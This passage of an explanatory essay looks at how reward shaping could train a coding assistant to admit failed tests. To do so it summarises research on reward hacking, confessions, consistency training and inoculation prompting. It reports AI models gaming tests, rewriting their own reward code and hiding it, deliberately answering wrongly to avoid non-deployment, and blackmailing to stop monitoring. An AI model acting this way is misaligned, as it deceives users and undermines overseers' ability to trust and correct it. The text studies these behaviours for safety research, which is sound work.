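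Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a similar problem in a maze experiment. The learner could try for a distant goal worth 1 or retreat to a nearby safe square worth c. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the learner always retreated at every value of c they tried from 0.3 upward. At 0.1 it almost stopped retreating, and at 0.2 it still had some success but soon stopped improving.

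Their remedy changes what training maximises. In the terms of the coding assistant, with the hint as the fallback, the new objective is

(1 − c) log P(full report) + c log[1 − P(false claim)].

The first term becomes very negative when full reports are rare, so the assistant can't do well by always hinting. The table applies this to the assistant's starting probabilities, with c = 0.4. The two columns use different scales, so pushes can only be compared within a column.

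| Message | Starting probability | Push from graded judge | Push from new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 0.90 | −0.041 | −0.90 |
| Vague hint | 0.09 | +0.032 | +0.27 |
| Full report | 0.01 | +0.010 | +0.63 |

The graded judge favours the hint three times as strongly as the full report, while the new objective favours the full report more than twice as strongly as the hint. The new objective looks like a better way to give partial credit, but the calculation assumes unlimited samples. About 92% of groups of eight samples would contain no full report, and in those groups the method can only favour hints over false claims.

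Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on mathematics, with prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. On a hard competition, the model answered wrongly 79.1% of the time when told always to answer, and 8.9% of the time with the most cautious prompt. Right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model also became more willing to abstain on unanswerable questions in other subjects, such as history and medicine. But abstaining is different from giving a vague hint, because "I don't know" is a complete and honest answer, while a vague hint leaves out something the assistant knows.

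### Paying separately for the admission

OpenAI has tried to remove the conflict between looking successful and admitting failure. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that give an answer and then write a separate report on whether it met the requirements. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and the report doesn't change the reward for the answer. A coding assistant that gamed the tests could therefore keep its reward for passing them and earn another by admitting what it did.

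The researchers expect training to favor honest reports because honesty is usually easier than lying. Suppose a false report fools the judge half the time. An honest report then gets more reward on average if the judge can confirm it more than half the time, which should be easy when the model points to its own mistake. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of set lengths for a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the model's reports rose to almost 100%.

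The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* states that models broke a rule and then hid it from the report 4.4% of the time. This is encouraging evidence that reward can teach models to admit failure. The benefit would probably be smaller for faults the judge couldn't find without help, because a report of "no problems" would then earn the full reward.

Barak and colleagues also graded the reports models gave after misbehaving, by whether a report admitted that the misbehaviour broke a requirement, mentioned it without drawing that conclusion, expressed uncertainty, omitted it or denied it. Training moved many reports from uncertainty to a clear admission. These grades would make a good scale for shaping, but the researchers used them only to measure the results and didn't test whether rewarding the middle grades would speed up learning.

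### Teaching a model to repeat its own good answers

Some models behave well when a request is simple and badly only when something in the prompt distracts them. The coding assistant might list both failures when shown the test log and asked which tests failed, but claim success when the user has just said that the ticket must close today. A developer could then use the assistant's own full report as the training example, without rewarding any hints.

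Consistency training works this way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had Google DeepMind models answer plain questions. They then added a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak, and fine-tuned each model to give its original answer anyway. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on answers that older models had written. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

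| Training answers | Resists user's wrong answer | General knowledge after that training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Older model's | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| Its own, fresh | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

Fresh answers were clearly better for training models to resist flattery. But the old answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, so their poor quality may have mattered more than their age or the fact that another model wrote them. For jailbreaks, the old answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the results were mixed. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on fresh answers blocked more attacks but also made it refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. In the small Gemma 3 4B, training on old answers cut the jailbreak success rate from 88.8% to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for fresh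 answers.

The researchers also tried matching the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its answers. This reduced flattery about as well as matching answers did. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it stopped far fewer jailbreaks, and 52.2% of them succeeded, but the model answered 95.2% of the harmless requests.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) also uses the model as its own teacher, by having it learn from how it behaves when its prompt includes written safety rules. This seems to cause less unnecessary refusal than ordinary SFT. Qwen2.5-7B answered 94.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before training, 88.8% after this method and 81.6% after SFT.

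These methods avoid the risks of rewarding bad intermediate behaviour, so a developer should try them before shaping. They can't help if the model also behaves badly on the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues discarded cases where it did, because training on them could have made the model consistently unsafe.

### Approximations to misconduct

Reward can also lead a model step by step toward worse conduct. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from agreeing with a user's politics to changing a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave the model access to a copy of its own training code, which it had never been rewarded for changing.

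The model rewrote its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the change in seven of those. A model without the earlier training never tried in 100,000 trials. Later training to stop the model from flattering users made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it. General training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

The setting was artificial, since the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a private place to plan. Still, the result is relevant to shaping, which relies on rewarding one behaviour to make the next more likely. Rewarding a vague hint could lead to a full report or to more skilful concealment.

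An Anthropic study of November 2025 found that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks can misbehave elsewhere. Jose and Stastny write that this misbehavior included cooperating with malicious actors and trying to undermine oversight. For their own version of the experiment, they changed the tests of 103 programming problems so that no correct program could pass. The model could still earn the reward by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. Models that learned to do this were more likely to frame a colleague or to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

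The training instruction that prevented the wider misconduct said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable in this case. Models trained with it still learned to cheat, but their scores for wider misconduct stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. One explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to be dishonest. Another team tried to repeat the Anthropic experiment and found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so the effect may depend on the model or the setting.

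The technique, called inoculation prompting, also works in SFT. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found in four settings that explicitly asking for a bad behaviour during training made models less likely to learn it. The prompts that best elicited the behaviour before training were also the best at keeping models from learning it. Another 2025 paper with the same main title reports that the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely stopped misconduct from spreading in models trained on three narrow sets of bad examples.

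A developer who rewards hints could apply this idea by telling the coding assistant that a brief sign of trouble is enough for this exercise. The assistant might then be less likely to learn that hiding details is acceptable in general. But the instruction could also keep it from learning the general habit of admitting trouble, which the rewards are meant to teach.

A model can behave well in ordinary tests even when a remedy hasn't fully worked. In the Anthropic study, later safety training improved the model's behaviour in chat but left problems in agent tasks. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) found a similar pattern after fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good chat. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code template.

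In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on good chat. After 10,000 chat examples, prompts that resembled code could still trigger misconduct. Training with inoculation prompts left similar triggers, sometimes including harmless instructions worded like those prompts. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model had written its own training examples. A developer should therefore test the coding assistant on unfamiliar coding tasks as well as in conversation after the hint stage.

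### One hint, several possible reasons

The judge gives "Some edge cases may need another look" a score of 0.4 whether the sentence is a first attempt at candour or a way to hide the failures and still have an excuse later. If the model already has both tendencies, this reward can strengthen both.

Barak and colleagues found a real example of a half-admission. In one test, the instructions said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed, and some models got answers wrong on purpose. In many of their later reports, these models admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say they had done so to stay under the limit. A judge that gave these reports partial credit for the admission could also reinforce leaving out the motive.

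Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models behave well because they expect a reward for it. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the program grading its code preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) and that OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

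grader gap = share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when leadership prefers them.

The gap ranges from −100 percentage points for a model that always follows leadership to 100 for one that always follows the grader, and it is near zero for a model that ignores both preferences. The method passed a check in which a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

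The team then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. The researchers also changed the documents to describe rewards for honesty or for finishing a task by any means. In one test, the model needed a restricted tool to finish the job but had promised not to use it. Beliefs about the grader affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's. This is strong evidence that reward training can make honesty depend on expected reward, though it doesn't show how common the problem is in models with safety training.

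An obvious reply is that a developer can vary the training cases until only the right reason earns a high reward. The table shows what the coding assistant would write for four possible reasons:

| Reason | Tests fail, user can see log | Tests pass | Tests fail, only judge can see log | Tests fail, nobody will check or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user needs to know | Full report | "Tests passed" | Full report | Full report |
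| The user might check | Full report | "Tests passed" | False claim | False claim |
| Worried messages are safest | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| The judge rewards it | Full report | "Tests passed" | Full report | Could be anything |

Training on the first three cases can rule out fear of the user and constant worry. Bottman and Oblomkov's results suggest that such contrasts matter a great deal. When they trained one bug-finding model only on faulty programs, it soon became much better at reporting bugs. But by step 30 it called every correct program buggy, although it had recognised 80% of them before training.

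More varied cases can't easily separate concern for the user from a wish to please the judge. A judge scores every message that earns a reward, so both motives lead to the same message each time. A developer could tell the assistant that nobody is scoring its work and then secretly score it, but the assistant might not believe the developer. If the judge makes mistakes, the two motives do lead to different messages, but training then rewards the assistant for following the judge.

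The model's activations provide some information that its messages don't. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the activations to distinguish puzzles where the conclusion followed from those where it didn't. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the classifier still separated the two kinds well, so the models apparently still represented the right answer when they gave the wrong one. For the coding assistant, a similar classifier might show that it had registered the failed tests when it wrote a hint. That would rule out ignorance, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant was becoming more candid or hiding what it knew.

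Højmark and colleagues' method tests the motive more directly. A developer could apply it to copies of the assistant from before and after the hint stage, using documents about whether the judge rewards candour or apparent success. If the later copies' honesty depends more on those documents than the earlier copies' does, the hint stage has probably made the assistant more eager to please the judge, and the developer should go back to the earlier version.
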